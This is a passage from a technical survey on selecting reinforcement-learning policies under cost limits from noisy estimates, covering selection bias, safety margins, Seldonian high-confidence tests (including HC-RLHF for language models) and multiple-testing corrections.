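Oliveira and Thompson (2017), in *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I*, assume only finite variances instead of the condition on tails. They prove that the errors in feasibility and optimality shrink like 1/√n and depend on the number of constraints only through its logarithm. Their main extra condition, metric regularity, requires any decision with a small violation to be close to a truly feasible one. For convex problems with a solution strictly within the limits, they also guarantee exact feasibility with high probability. The one-half example is such a problem, so this guarantee can't hold for the plain sampled problem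 and has to involve a tighter limit.

An infeasible choice is less likely when the true optimum is away from the boundary. Liu (2020), in *On Feasibility of Sample Average Approximation Solutions*, proves that the probability of an infeasible solution then falls exponentially with the sample size. The proof is for convex problems with a different kind of constraint, where a decision is infeasible if it may leave no workable second step. The comparable case for policies would be one where the highest-reward policy has a cost well below the limit.

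### Several limits at once

With several constraints, the best policy may reach more than one cost limit. Suppose the evaluator can adjust each of m costs separately and chooses the policy whose estimated costs all equal their limits. This policy is feasible only if none of the m costs is underestimated. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, that happens with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the chosen policy is infeasible 75% of the time with two limits and 94% with four.

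The chance that both limits hold also depends on the correlation ρ between the two errors. If the errors are normal, this chance is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), with the angle in radians. It is one third at ρ = 0.5, one sixth at ρ = −0.5, and zero at ρ = −1, when the two costs trade off perfectly.

The same arithmetic makes the rule reject feasible policies. A policy whose four true costs are exactly at their limits is feasible, but it passes only 6% of the time. A policy that breaks one limit by 0.05 and is well within the other three passes 23% of the time, almost four times as often.

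When constraints set opposing limits on the same quantity, estimation error can leave no policy that satisfies the sampled constraints. In *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Programming with Equality Constraints* (2022), Lew, Bonalli and Pavone study constraints that fix an expected value exactly, which is equivalent to setting equal upper and lower limits. In one of their examples, the sampled problem has no solution half the time. In another, it has none with probability 1, although the true problem has an obvious solution. More data doesn't help in either case. If they loosen the sampled constraint by an amount that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, the solutions converge to the true ones.

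### Two biases in opposite directions

The plug-in estimate of a fixed policy's violation is too high on average, but after selection it is usually too low. For example, the policy with a true cost of 0.55 has a true violation of 0.05. Over all evaluations with 20 episodes, its estimated violation averages 0.059, but it is 0 in every evaluation where the policy passes the check.

The first average covers every evaluation, while the second covers only those in which the evaluator might deploy the policy. The two biases don't usefully cancel, because the upward bias also penalizes policies exactly at their limits, while infeasible policies that appear feasible have an estimated violation of zero.

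### Reused episodes and repeated checks

Training is itself a form of selection, because the learner shifts towards actions that did well in its episodes, and some of them did well by luck. The average costs in those episodes can therefore underestimate the resulting policy's true costs, just as a model's training loss is usually lower than its loss on new data. Liu and colleagues describe that gap as closely related to the optimizer's curse.

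The regulator's cost measurements after each round are unbiased for each iterate. But when an evaluator uses those same measurements to pick the round with the lowest cost, the measurement for the chosen round is too low on average, as with any minimum selected from noisy estimates.

Adding new episodes removes only part of this bias if the old ones stay in the average, so the evaluator has to use the new episodes alone. In the earlier example of 20 policies with a true cost of 0.55, the lowest estimate averages 0.42. If the evaluator runs 20 new episodes of that policy, they average 0.55. Pooling all 40 episodes gives 0.49 on average, so the policy still tends to look feasible.

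Even fresh episodes give little protection against accepting an infeasible policy if the evaluator repeats the check until a policy passes. The policy with a true cost of 0.55 passes a single 20-episode check 23% of the time, but it has a 73% chance of passing at least one of five checks and a 92% chance of passing at least one of ten. A stricter check only delays the error. If each infeasible candidate has a 5% chance of passing, an evaluator who tests one after another will more likely than not accept one by the fourteenth.

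Wang and Ahmed's validation procedure repeats a check until an answer passes. They solve the sampled problem and estimate the answer's cost on a separate, larger sample. The answer passes if this estimate is at least two standard errors below the true limit. If it fails, they tighten the limit in the sampled problem and try again with the same pass mark. An answer exactly at the limit would pass each check about 2.3% of the time, so for ten answers just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes could reach 21%. The risk is probably much smaller in practice, because each tightening makes the next answer more likely to be feasible. They also use 50,000 samples per check, so an infeasible answer has to be very close to the limit to have any real chance of passing. But the confidence level they report for the accepted answer is that of a single check and doesn't account for the earlier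 failures.

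## Which selection rules reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that look feasible often selects an infeasible one. The table shows the results of applying other rules to the same kind of estimates, with a single cost that has a limit of 0.5. Each policy ran for 100 episodes, and the standard deviation of its cost per episode was 0.3, so each estimated cost has a standard error of 0.03.

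| Policy | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Violation | Reward rank | Violation rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The feasible-first rule picks policy 4. A rule that puts the smallest violation first and breaks ties by reward also picks policy 4, because policies 4 and 5 tie at zero. The two rules differ only when no policy looks feasible. The first then returns nothing, while the second returns the policy with the smallest estimated violation. (The estimated positive-part Lagrangian at a multiplier of 2 would pick policy 2.)

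The last three columns belong to the minimax-rank rule, which Cotter and colleagues used to choose training settings and saved iterates:

1. Rank the candidates by reward, best first.
2. Rank them by their worst violation, with all feasible-looking candidates sharing rank 1.
3. Give each candidate the worse of its two ranks.
4. Pick the candidate with the lowest result, and break ties by reward.

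This rule picks policy 3, which looks infeasible. The rule's advantage is that no other candidate can have both a higher estimated reward and a smaller estimated violation than the policy it picks. But the choice depends on which other policies are on the list. If two more feasible policies with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 were added, policy 3's violation rank would drop to 5 and the rule would pick policy 4 instead.

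The version in the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library (*candidates.py*, 2018) behaves differently. It ranks the violations of each constraint separately and, by default, uses reward only to break ties. If any candidate looks feasible, the default selects the same one as the feasible-first rule.

All these rules treat the estimates as exact. Policies 3 and 4 fall on opposite sides of the limit because their estimated costs differ by 0.03. If the errors in these estimates are independent, the estimated costs of two policies with identical true costs would differ by at least that much in nearly half of all evaluations. The rules also treat policy 4 as no less feasible than policy 5, although policy 4's estimated cost is a third of a standard error below the limit and policy 5's is more than five standard errors below it.

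### The best mixture of the saved iterates

If a random draw is acceptable, the evaluator can look for the best weights on the iterates instead of the best single one. With weights p₁ to p_T, the linear program is:

maximise Σₜ pₜ R̂(πₜ) subject to Σₜ pₜ Ĉᵢ(πₜ) ≤ bᵢ for every i, Σₜ pₜ = 1 and every pₜ ≥ 0.

The mixture needs at most m + 1 iterates, however many are available. If the program has a solution, some optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed weights. With T weights, a corner is a point where at least T of the conditions hold with equality. The requirement that the weights sum to one is one equality, and the m limits provide at most m more. At least T − m − 1 weights must therefore be zero, which leaves at most m + 1 positive weights. Each limit that the mixture stays strictly below lowers this maximum by one.

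For the five policies, the program puts a weight of 0.8 on policy 2 and 0.2 on policy 5. The mixture has an estimated cost of 0.5 and an estimated reward of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for policy 4. But it meets the limit only on average, and four episodes out of five would run policy 2, whose estimated cost exceeds the limit.

Because the program tends to select iterates with underestimated costs, it can violate the constraint by a large margin. Suppose training saved 50 copies of a policy with reward 1 and cost 0.8, and 50 copies of a policy with reward 0 and cost 0.2. The evaluator knows the rewards but estimates each copy's cost from 20 separate episodes. The program then combines the copy with the lowest estimated cost from each group. By the normal approximation, the lowest of 50 estimates is on average about 0.15 below the true cost, so the mixture's true cost is about 0.65 although its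 estimated cost is 0.50.

A uniform mixture of all 100 copies would not have this problem, because its estimated cost is an average over 2,000 episodes, with a standard error of 0.007. The program concentrates the weight on two copies, which removes most of that averaging and favors copies whose estimation errors happen to make them look best.

### Last, best and mixed iterates in classification

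The main experimental comparison of these choices comes from classification rather than reinforcement learning. In 2018, Cotter and colleagues trained classifiers on seven datasets under constraints such as a minimum accuracy for each region. They compared the last iterate, the best iterate by the minimax-rank rule, the uniform mixture and the linear program's mixture. They used the training data to select the best iterate and the linear program's mixture.

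The table gives test error and the largest test violation for the training method with the strongest theoretical guarantee.

| Task | Last iterate | Best iterate | Uniform mixture | Program's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 14.4%, 0.022 | 14.4%, 0.015 | 14.4%, 0.029 | 14.3%, 0.056 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 31.6%, 0.048 | 31.3%, 0.036 | 32.2%, 0.055 | 31.7%, 0.011 |
| Matching business listings | 19.3%, 0.085 | 17.0%, 0.171 | 17.6%, 0.193 | 19.8%, 0.090 |
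| Searches that need a map | 30.0%, 0.019 | 30.0%, 0.018 | 30.2%, 0.020 | 30.0%, 0.018 |
| Filtering search results | 32.0%, 0.012 | 31.9%, 0.016 | 32.2%, 0.023 | 32.4%, 0.013 |

On the other two datasets, all four choices came within 0.002 of meeting the constraints. With this training method, the best iterate was never worse than the program's mixture on both measures. On the map task, the two were the same classifier because the program put all its weight on one iterate. Cotter and colleagues also report that the last iterate did worse than the best one on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and performed similarly on the other three.

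The description "similar" omits a large trade-off on the business listings, where the best iterate had the lowest error but twice the last iterate's violation. The rank rule allows this because a good error rank can offset a violation. For a hard limit, the last iterate would have been the better of the two, though neither met the limit.

The strongest evidence against taking the last iterate comes from a simpler training method that replaces the constraints with smooth approximations. On COMPAS, that method's last iterate had a higher test error than a classifier trained without constraints (32.3% compared with 31.1%), and its test violation was only slightly lower (0.100 compared with 0.108).

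On the business listings, the program's mixture met every constraint exactly on the training data but exceeded one by 0.090 on the test data. Most of this increase looks like ordinary overfitting during training rather than a result of the program's choice of weights, because the uniform mixture's violation rose by a similar amount, from 0.095 to 0.193. Some of the constraints covered countries with very little data.

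The smaller differences in the table may be noise. One of the Adult constraints is measured on 179 positive test examples, so the measured rate can have a standard error of up to 0.037. The best iterate and the program's mixture differ by 0.041, which is only slightly more. Still, the results somewhat support deploying a well-chosen single iterate. Cotter and colleagues advise practitioners to expect to overfit the constraints and to add some slack to them, especially when there is little constraint data.

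### Shrinking noisy estimates

An evaluator can correct the estimates before comparing policies with the limit. Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the average across all candidates, because an extreme estimate is probably extreme partly by chance. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is a Bayesian model of this kind.

Suppose the candidates' true costs are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard error σ. The best guess at a policy's true cost is then:

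shrunken cost = μ + w (Ĉ − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The evaluator can estimate μ as the average of the cost estimates and τ² as their variance minus σ². If μ is 0.55, τ is 0.05 and each policy ran for 20 episodes, σ is 0.067 and w is 0.36. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.45 then has a shrunken cost of 0.51 and only about a 36% chance of being feasible, even though its estimate is comfortably within the limit. If the model is right, these figures hold even for a policy chosen for its low estimate, because the calculation already accounts for luck.

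In the earlier example, all 20 policies have a true cost of 0.55, so their estimated costs vary only because of noise. The estimate of τ² is then close to zero, and every shrunken cost is close to 0.55, so the policies that looked feasible by chance mostly no longer do.

Shrinkage depends on the candidates being similar. Suppose 99 policies have a true cost of 0.40 and one has a true cost of 0.60. With 20 episodes each, w is only 0.08. Even if the bad policy's estimate is exactly 0.60, shrinkage lowers it to 0.42, and the policy appears safe. Shrinkage reduces the average error across policies, but it can make the estimate for an unusual policy much worse. Constrained training tends to produce unusual policies because it swings between extremes. Shrinkage is therefore more useful for ranking rewards than for deciding whether a policy meets a hard limit.

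### Adding a margin

A margin κ tightens the check, so that a candidate passes only if Ĉᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ − κ for every constraint. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) presents it as one way to raise confidence in a constraint based on sample averages. For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin that makes every accepted candidate feasible with probability at least 1 − δ:

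1. An infeasible policy breaks at least one limit. Pick one such limit, i, so that Cᵢ(π) > bᵢ.
2. The policy can pass only if its estimate Ĉᵢ(π) is at least κ below the true cost. The chance of that is at most e^(−2nκ²).
3. There are at most T infeasible candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is at most T e^(−2nκ²).
4. Setting this equal to δ gives κ = √(ln(T/δ) / (2n)).

The margin doesn't depend on the number of constraints, because an infeasible policy is accepted only if it passes the check on a limit it breaks. It is therefore enough to cover one possible error per policy, whereas confidence bounds on every cost would have to cover mT errors, one for each of the m constraints on each of the T policies. With 100 candidates and 100 episodes each, the margin is 0.195 at 95% confidence. The evaluator can then choose any accepted policy, such as the one with the highest estimated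 reward.

For the five policies in the table, the margin is 0.152, which tightens the limit to 0.348, and only policy 5 passes. A margin based on Student's t and the observed standard deviation is smaller, about 0.07, but relies on the normal approximation. Only policy 5 passes with that margin too.

### What the margin costs in reward

Let V(b) be the highest expected reward that any mixture can reach under a limit b. Lowering the limit by κ costs about λ\*κ, for the following reason:

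1. A mixture D that meets the tightened limit leaves at least κ of the original allowance unused. Its ordinary Lagrangian at λ\* is therefore at least R(D) + λ\*κ.
2. No mixture's Lagrangian at λ\* exceeds V(b).
3. So R(D) is at most V(b) − λ\*κ, and the margin costs at least λ\*κ.

By the same argument, starting from the tightened problem, the loss in expected reward is at most κ times that problem's optimal multiplier. This multiplier is close to λ\* when λ\* is unique and κ is small. With several constraints, the loss is about κ times the sum of the optimal multipliers.

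In the running example λ\* is 1, so a margin of 0.05 lowers the best mixture's reward from 0.50 to 0.45. If the estimates in the table were exact, λ\* for those five policies would be 2, and a margin of 0.07 would lower the best mixture's reward from 0.72 to 0.58. A margin on a limit whose multiplier is zero does not lower the reward, so in the warehouse the evaluator could probably tighten the limits on large containers and robot workload with almost no loss of reward.

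The reward lost to a margin varies less smoothly for single policies than for mixtures, because the list offers only certain combinations of reward and cost. Going from policy 4 to policy 5 loses 0.20 of estimated reward, compared with 0.14 for the mixture. In the running example, any margin up to 0.5 loses no reward, because the feasible-first rule picks policy B with or without it. Some good policies also fail the tightened limit by chance. A policy whose true cost equals that limit passes only about half the time, and a policy needs a true cost of about b − 2κ to be almost sure of passing.

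A margin that covers the worst case is often larger than necessary. The table applies two margins to the earlier list of 21 policies with true costs from 0.40 to 0.60, using 200 separate episodes for each policy.

| Margin | Winner infeasible | Average true cost of winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.506 |
| 0.035, enough for one policy | 2.3% | 0.471 |
| 0.060, enough for all 21 | below 0.1% | 0.446 |

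The smaller margin works here because most infeasible policies are well over the limit. If 20 policies were all just over the limit and their estimation errors were independent, at least one would pass with the smaller margin 64% of the time.

### Choosing the margin by validation

Lam and Qian tune the size of the margin instead of setting it for the worst case. They split the data in two. With the first part, they solve the problem once for each of several margins, which gives a range of solutions from risky to cautious. With the second part, they estimate how well each solution meets the constraint, then choose the one with the best objective value among those whose estimates meet it by a second margin. This second margin has to cover only the solutions already found, not every possible decision.

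The second margin has three proposed versions. The simplest uses the standard margin from the normal distribution for a single solution. The other two use the distribution of the largest error along the path, computed from the observed correlations between the solutions' errors. One applies the same margin to every solution, and the other scales the margin to each solution's standard deviation.

In one experiment, Lam and Qian solved a linear problem with ten decision variables and a condition that had to hold with 90% probability. They used 100 observations for each part, aimed for a feasible answer 95% of the time, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Lower objective values are better.

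| Check on the second part | Feasible answers | Average objective |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 76.9% | −5.15 |
| Margin for one solution | 97.5% | −4.43 |
| Largest error, scaled | 98.5% | −4.20 |
| Largest error, same for all | 99.9% | −3.68 |
| Conventional cautious method, no validation | 100% | −3.57 |

The conventional method did worst on the objective even though it knew the true mean and covariance of the data. In a different experiment, with 150 observations in the first part of the data and 50 in the second, which was used for validation, the margin for one solution gave feasible answers only 85.1% of the time, and using no margin did so 44.7% of the time. Lam and Qian point to the small validation sample and the chance that the path contained no feasible solution. With 250 observations in each part, the margin for one solution gave feasible answers 95.6% of the time.

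The simplest margin relies on conditions that a list of saved policies may not meet. Lam and Qian evaluate every solution on the same data, and neighbouring solutions on the path have nearly equal estimation errors. As the sample grows, the choice settles near one solution, so only the error there matters. Saved policies can jump between extremes during training, and their errors are independent if each policy is evaluated on separate episodes.

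The margins based on the largest error are safer for such a list, and they can be smaller if the evaluator runs every policy on the same random seeds, since this can correlate the policies' errors. For 20 policies with equal standard errors, the margin is 2.80 standard errors if the errors are independent, almost the same as the union bound's 2.81. It falls to about 2.2 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9.

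An evaluator can build a similar path without retraining. They use a first batch of episodes to select one policy for each of, say, ten margins, then check the selected policies, at most ten, on a second batch. With 100 episodes per policy in the second batch, Hoeffding's margin is 0.163 for ten policies and 0.195 for 100.

UMass' *Candidate Selection* describes a stricter first stage for a procedure that ends with a separate safety test. The first stage doubles the margin the test is expected to use, so that the candidate has a good chance of passing.

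### When no candidate passes

A large margin or a poor list of candidates may leave no acceptable policy. The selection functions in TensorFlow still return a result, without a warning. If no mixture looks feasible, the mixture function searches for the mixture with the smallest violation and returns it. The function for single policies always returns one of the candidates.

The default rule for choosing a single policy can pick one with a much larger violation than another available policy. Suppose three policies exceed two limits by (0.02, 0), (0.01, 0.30) and (0, 0.40). The first policy has the smallest worst violation, 0.02, but it ranks third on the first constraint. The rule picks the second policy, despite its violation of 0.30, because it ranks second on both constraints.

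Loosening the limit makes the sampled problem more likely to have a solution. *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (2016) gives an example in which the sampled problem has no solution about 13% of the time, and finds that loosening its constraint makes the results much more stable. Loosening the constraint helps estimate the best achievable value, but it gives up the protection that a margin provides.

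*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) proves results for training with either a loosened or a tightened limit. Loosening the limit returns a mixture of policies that may break the real limit by up to six times the estimation error. Tightening it returns a feasible mixture, but only if the error is at most a sixth of the slack, which is the largest amount by which any policy can stay inside the limit. More episodes can therefore help when the margin is too large for the slack. If no policy on the list is feasible, more training is needed, perhaps with a lower limit.

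In the meantime, the evaluator can deploy a known safe policy. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) starts from such a policy and gradually mixes in a more rewarding one that may be infeasible. If the safe policy's constraint cost is at most 0.2 and the other's is at most 0.6, a limit of 0.5 allows the second policy in up to 75% of episodes. If the application requires a single feasible policy, the evaluator has to run the safe policy in every episode.

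## How can a chosen policy be shown to meet its limits?

A margin for a list of candidates is large because it has to cover every policy the evaluator might pick. It can be much smaller if the evaluator picks one policy first and then tests only that policy on new episodes. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed a method of this kind for reinforcement learning:

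1. Use one batch of episodes to choose a single candidate, by any rule.
2. Take a second batch, which played no part in the choice, and compute an upper confidence bound on each of the candidate's expected costs.
3. Return the candidate if every bound is within its limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The last two steps are the safety test. Under Hoeffding's bound, it takes 25,400 episodes to give each of 100 policies a margin of 0.122. Choosing with 100 episodes per policy and then testing the winner on another 100 gives the winner the same margin with 10,100 episodes in total.

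"No Solution Found" means that the episodes don't provide enough evidence that the candidate is feasible, though it may still be. This outcome counts as safe under the guarantee, so the system needs a safe policy to fall back on.

### Why new episodes remove selection bias

The proof treats the first batch as already finished.

1. Once the first batch is complete, the candidate is one particular policy. The second batch is independent of the first, so it is an ordinary sample of that policy's episodes, and its average cost is an unbiased estimate.
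2. Suppose the candidate is infeasible and breaks limit i. It can pass only if the upper bound on cost i is within the limit, and therefore below the true cost. A valid bound is that low with probability at most δ.
3. If the candidate is feasible, the procedure can't return an infeasible policy at all.
4. So the chance of returning an infeasible policy is at most δ after every possible first batch, and therefore also on average over first batches.

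The proof does not depend on how the evaluator chose the candidate. The evaluator can use the estimated Lagrangian, the minimax-rank rule or a guess, although a poor rule will produce more failures. As with the margin for a list of policies, δ needs no correction when there are several constraints.

### What the guarantee means

The procedure has at most a δ chance of returning an infeasible policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, explain this guarantee in terms of repeated datasets. If someone drew many complete datasets and ran the procedure on each, at most about a fraction δ of the results would be unacceptable. The guarantee doesn't give the probability that a particular returned policy is infeasible, because that policy is either feasible or not.

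When few candidates are feasible, the share of returned policies that violate the limit can be much higher than the test's error level. Suppose 100 teams each test one candidate at the 5% level, using 100 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 0.3. Ninety candidates have true costs just over the limit of 0.5, and ten have a true cost of 0.45. On average, about 4.5 infeasible candidates and 5 feasible ones pass. Nearly half of the returned policies are infeasible, although fewer than 5% of the teams receive one.

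Policies that wrongly pass are usually slightly over the limit. With the same 100 episodes, a policy with a true cost of 0.55 passes about once in 2,000 tests.

### How many test episodes?

A feasible policy can also fail the test. If its true cost equals the limit, it passes only about 5% of the time. The probability that a feasible policy passes, called the test's power, depends on how far its true cost is below the limit.

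With Student's bound in a large sample, a policy passes if its estimated cost is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit. For it to pass 90% of the time, that threshold has to be 1.282 standard errors above the true cost. The gap must therefore equal 2.926 standard errors:

n = (2.926 × standard deviation / gap)².

For a true cost of 0.45, a limit of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives about 310 episodes. The table shows how this number changes with the true cost and the bound. The betting column uses the large-sample formula.

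| True cost | Student's t | Betting | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 80 | 125 | 260 |
| 0.45 | 310 | 500 | 1,035 |
| 0.49 | 7,700 | 12,500 | 25,900 |

Halving the gap between a policy's cost and the limit quadruples the number of episodes needed to show that the policy meets the limit. It therefore usually makes sense to choose a candidate some way inside the limit, even if a policy slightly closer to it has a higher estimated reward. With four constraints, the candidate has to pass a separate test for each. If all four costs are 0.45 and their errors are independent, a 90% chance of passing all four tests takes about 465 episodes with Student's bound.

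### Testing on another policy's episodes

Thomas and his co-authors designed their 2015 method for cases where running an untested policy would be risky, such as choosing advertisements for real customers. Their data came from older policies, and their earlier paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), showed how to bound a new policy's expected return from such data.

Importance weighting uses episodes from an old policy to estimate the average cost of a new one. It multiplies each episode's total by the probability that the new policy would take the episode's actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. In the running example, suppose the old policy chose A half the time and the new one chooses it 60% of the time. Episodes of A then get a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and episodes of B get a weight of 0.8. The old data has an average cost of 0.5, all of it from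 A, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which is the correct cost of the new policy.

An episode's weight is the product of the weights at each of its steps. If the policies differ in this way at each of 100 steps, one episode's weight can exceed 80 million. The episode weights still average 1, but their standard deviation is about 7, so a weighted estimate can be far noisier than one from the new policy's own episodes. This is one reason to use much of the data for the test. Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of their episodes to choose a candidate and the rest to test it.

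A long upper tail is less dangerous for rewards than for costs. It can lead an evaluator to underestimate the mean, which makes a lower bound on reward cautious but can make an upper bound on cost too low. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the evaluator can avoid this by weighting 1 − cost instead of cost. Subtracting a lower bound on the expected value of 1 − cost from 1 gives an upper bound on the expected cost, and underestimating the mean then makes that upper bound higher, which is cautious.

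Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. On this problem, the fully guaranteed bound found safe improvements with 900 episodes, while an approximate bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate the error, needed as few as 50. Across all the methods, fewer than 0.6% of the policies declared safe on Mountain Car were unsafe, below the allowed 5%. On the other two test problems, no policy declared safe was unsafe.

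Those experiments repeated the procedure many times and reused old test episodes in later tests. The later tests were not strictly valid, because the old episodes had influenced which policies came next. Thomas and his co-authors accepted this because they expected their bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the error.

Even if every test uses new episodes, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy grows with the number of tests. The original paper bounded this chance at 2δ for k tests at level δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ, which is 50% for ten tests at the 5% level. An evaluator who may need several attempts can keep the total risk below δ, however many candidates fail, by testing the first at δ/2, the second at δ/4 and so on.

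### Seldonian algorithms

The 2019 paper turned the method into a general framework. It calls an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if the chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution is at most δ. The user defines what is unacceptable and chooses δ, and the algorithm's designer has to make the guarantee hold. An algorithm is quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on an approximation such as Student's bound.

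One experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that the new policy should not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the existing policy. A conventional algorithm often proposed policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

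### A safety test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the framework to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Each episode is one prompt and one response. A reward model scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both are neural networks trained on pairs of responses that people compared. The limit, τ, applies to the average cost score.

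Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the language model to maximise reward while keeping the average cost score plus a margin within τ. The margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, and the authors make it larger than the test requires because training compares many versions of the model on the same data.
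3. Generate responses to the test prompts and compute Student's upper bound on the average cost score. Return the model if it passes, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Training uses a Lagrangian with a multiplier, as in the warehouse example. As printed, the test compares the bound with 0 instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but when τ is −12, a model with an average score of −1 could pass. Subtracting τ from every score before the test fixes this.

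The first experiment ran the method 30 times at δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, on training sets of 1,000 prompts. All 30 resulting models were safe according to the cost model on a large held-out dataset. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the 10% that the method allows. But the training sets were resampled from the same data, so the trials were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the same 30 models would have resulted without it. The experiment is therefore no evidence that the test catches unsafe models.

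The second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a cost constraint but no margin or test. This experiment used a larger model, with about 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts, and ran one trial at each limit.

| Limit τ on average cost score | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe |
| −4 | Safe | Safe |
| −7 | Safe | Safe |
| −9 | Unsafe | Safe |
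| −12 | Unsafe | Safe |

The result is encouraging, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial can't establish a failure rate. The difference at the two strictest limits could also come entirely from the margin used in training.

A more basic problem is that a limit of 0 in HC-RLHF has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. The cost model's training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would leave that objective unchanged but could make a passing language model fail. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

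Some evidence comes from outside the cost model. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

### Testing several candidates at once

If an evaluator tests only one candidate policy and it fails, the evaluator is left without a policy that passed, even when others would have. Testing several candidates avoids this but gives infeasible policies more chances to pass. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) puts the chance of at least one false pass in N uncorrected tests at 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. With δ = 0.05, this is 23% for five independent tests of policies just over the limit.

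The corrections are easiest to describe with p-values. A policy's p-value is the smallest δ at which its upper bound is still within the limit. A small p-value is strong evidence that the policy is feasible, because an infeasible policy has a p-value of 0.05 or below in at most 5% of evaluations.

**Bonferroni's correction** passes a policy if its p-value is at most δ/N. This is the union bound again.

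**Holm's method**, which Sture Holm published in 1979, compares the smallest p-value with δ/N, the next smallest with δ/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Policies whose p-values come before that point pass. Suppose k of the policies are infeasible. When the first of them passes, at least k policies are still on the list, so its p-value must be at most δ/k. By the union bound, the chance that any of the k infeasible policies has a p-value that small is at most δ. Holm's method therefore gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and always passes at least as many policies.

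**Fixed-order testing** requires the evaluator to order the policies before seeing the test episodes, which can be done using an earlier batch. The evaluator then tests each policy in turn at the full δ until one fails. An infeasible policy can pass only if the first infeasible policy in the order passes, which has probability at most δ.

The table shows the results of applying all three methods to five policies, with a limit of 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Each policy ran for 100 test episodes, which gave a standard error of 0.03, and the p-values use the normal approximation. The fixed order runs from policy 1 to policy 5.

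| Policy | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.380 | 0.00003 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.425 | 0.006 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.434 | 0.014 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.445 | 0.033 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.470 | 0.159 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The best policy that passes has an estimated reward of 0.52 under Bonferroni's correction, 0.55 under Holm's method and 0.60 under fixed-order testing. But if fixed-order testing had started with policy 5 because of its high reward, it would have stopped at once and passed no policies.

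The evaluator could also have used all 500 test episodes on one policy. The threshold for passing would then be an estimated cost of 0.478. Policy 4 would almost certainly pass if its true cost were 0.445, and policy 5 would pass about 72% of the time if its true cost were 0.47. Testing a single policy is therefore better when the first batch already points to a good candidate.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) combines these ideas into a general procedure for choosing a model's settings, which applies directly to saved policies. The procedure computes a p-value for each candidate, applies any correction that limits the chance of a false pass to δ, and returns every candidate that passes. With several constraints, a candidate's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the separate limits.

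The evaluator may then pick any policy that passed, and may use the same episodes to find the one with the highest estimated reward. This is safe because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that passed is feasible. The estimated reward of the highest-scoring policy is still too high on average, because the test covers only the costs.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible correction in which each candidate starts with a share of δ. When a candidate passes, its share goes to other candidates according to weights set in advance. Fixed-order testing is the special case where the first candidate starts with all of δ, which moves to the next candidate after each pass. In an image-classification experiment with two constraints and δ = 0.1, the flexible method broke a limit in about 10% of trials, which is about the most that δ allows. Bonferroni's correction usually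 has an error rate well below δ, so it rejects more good candidates than necessary.

### Recent extensions

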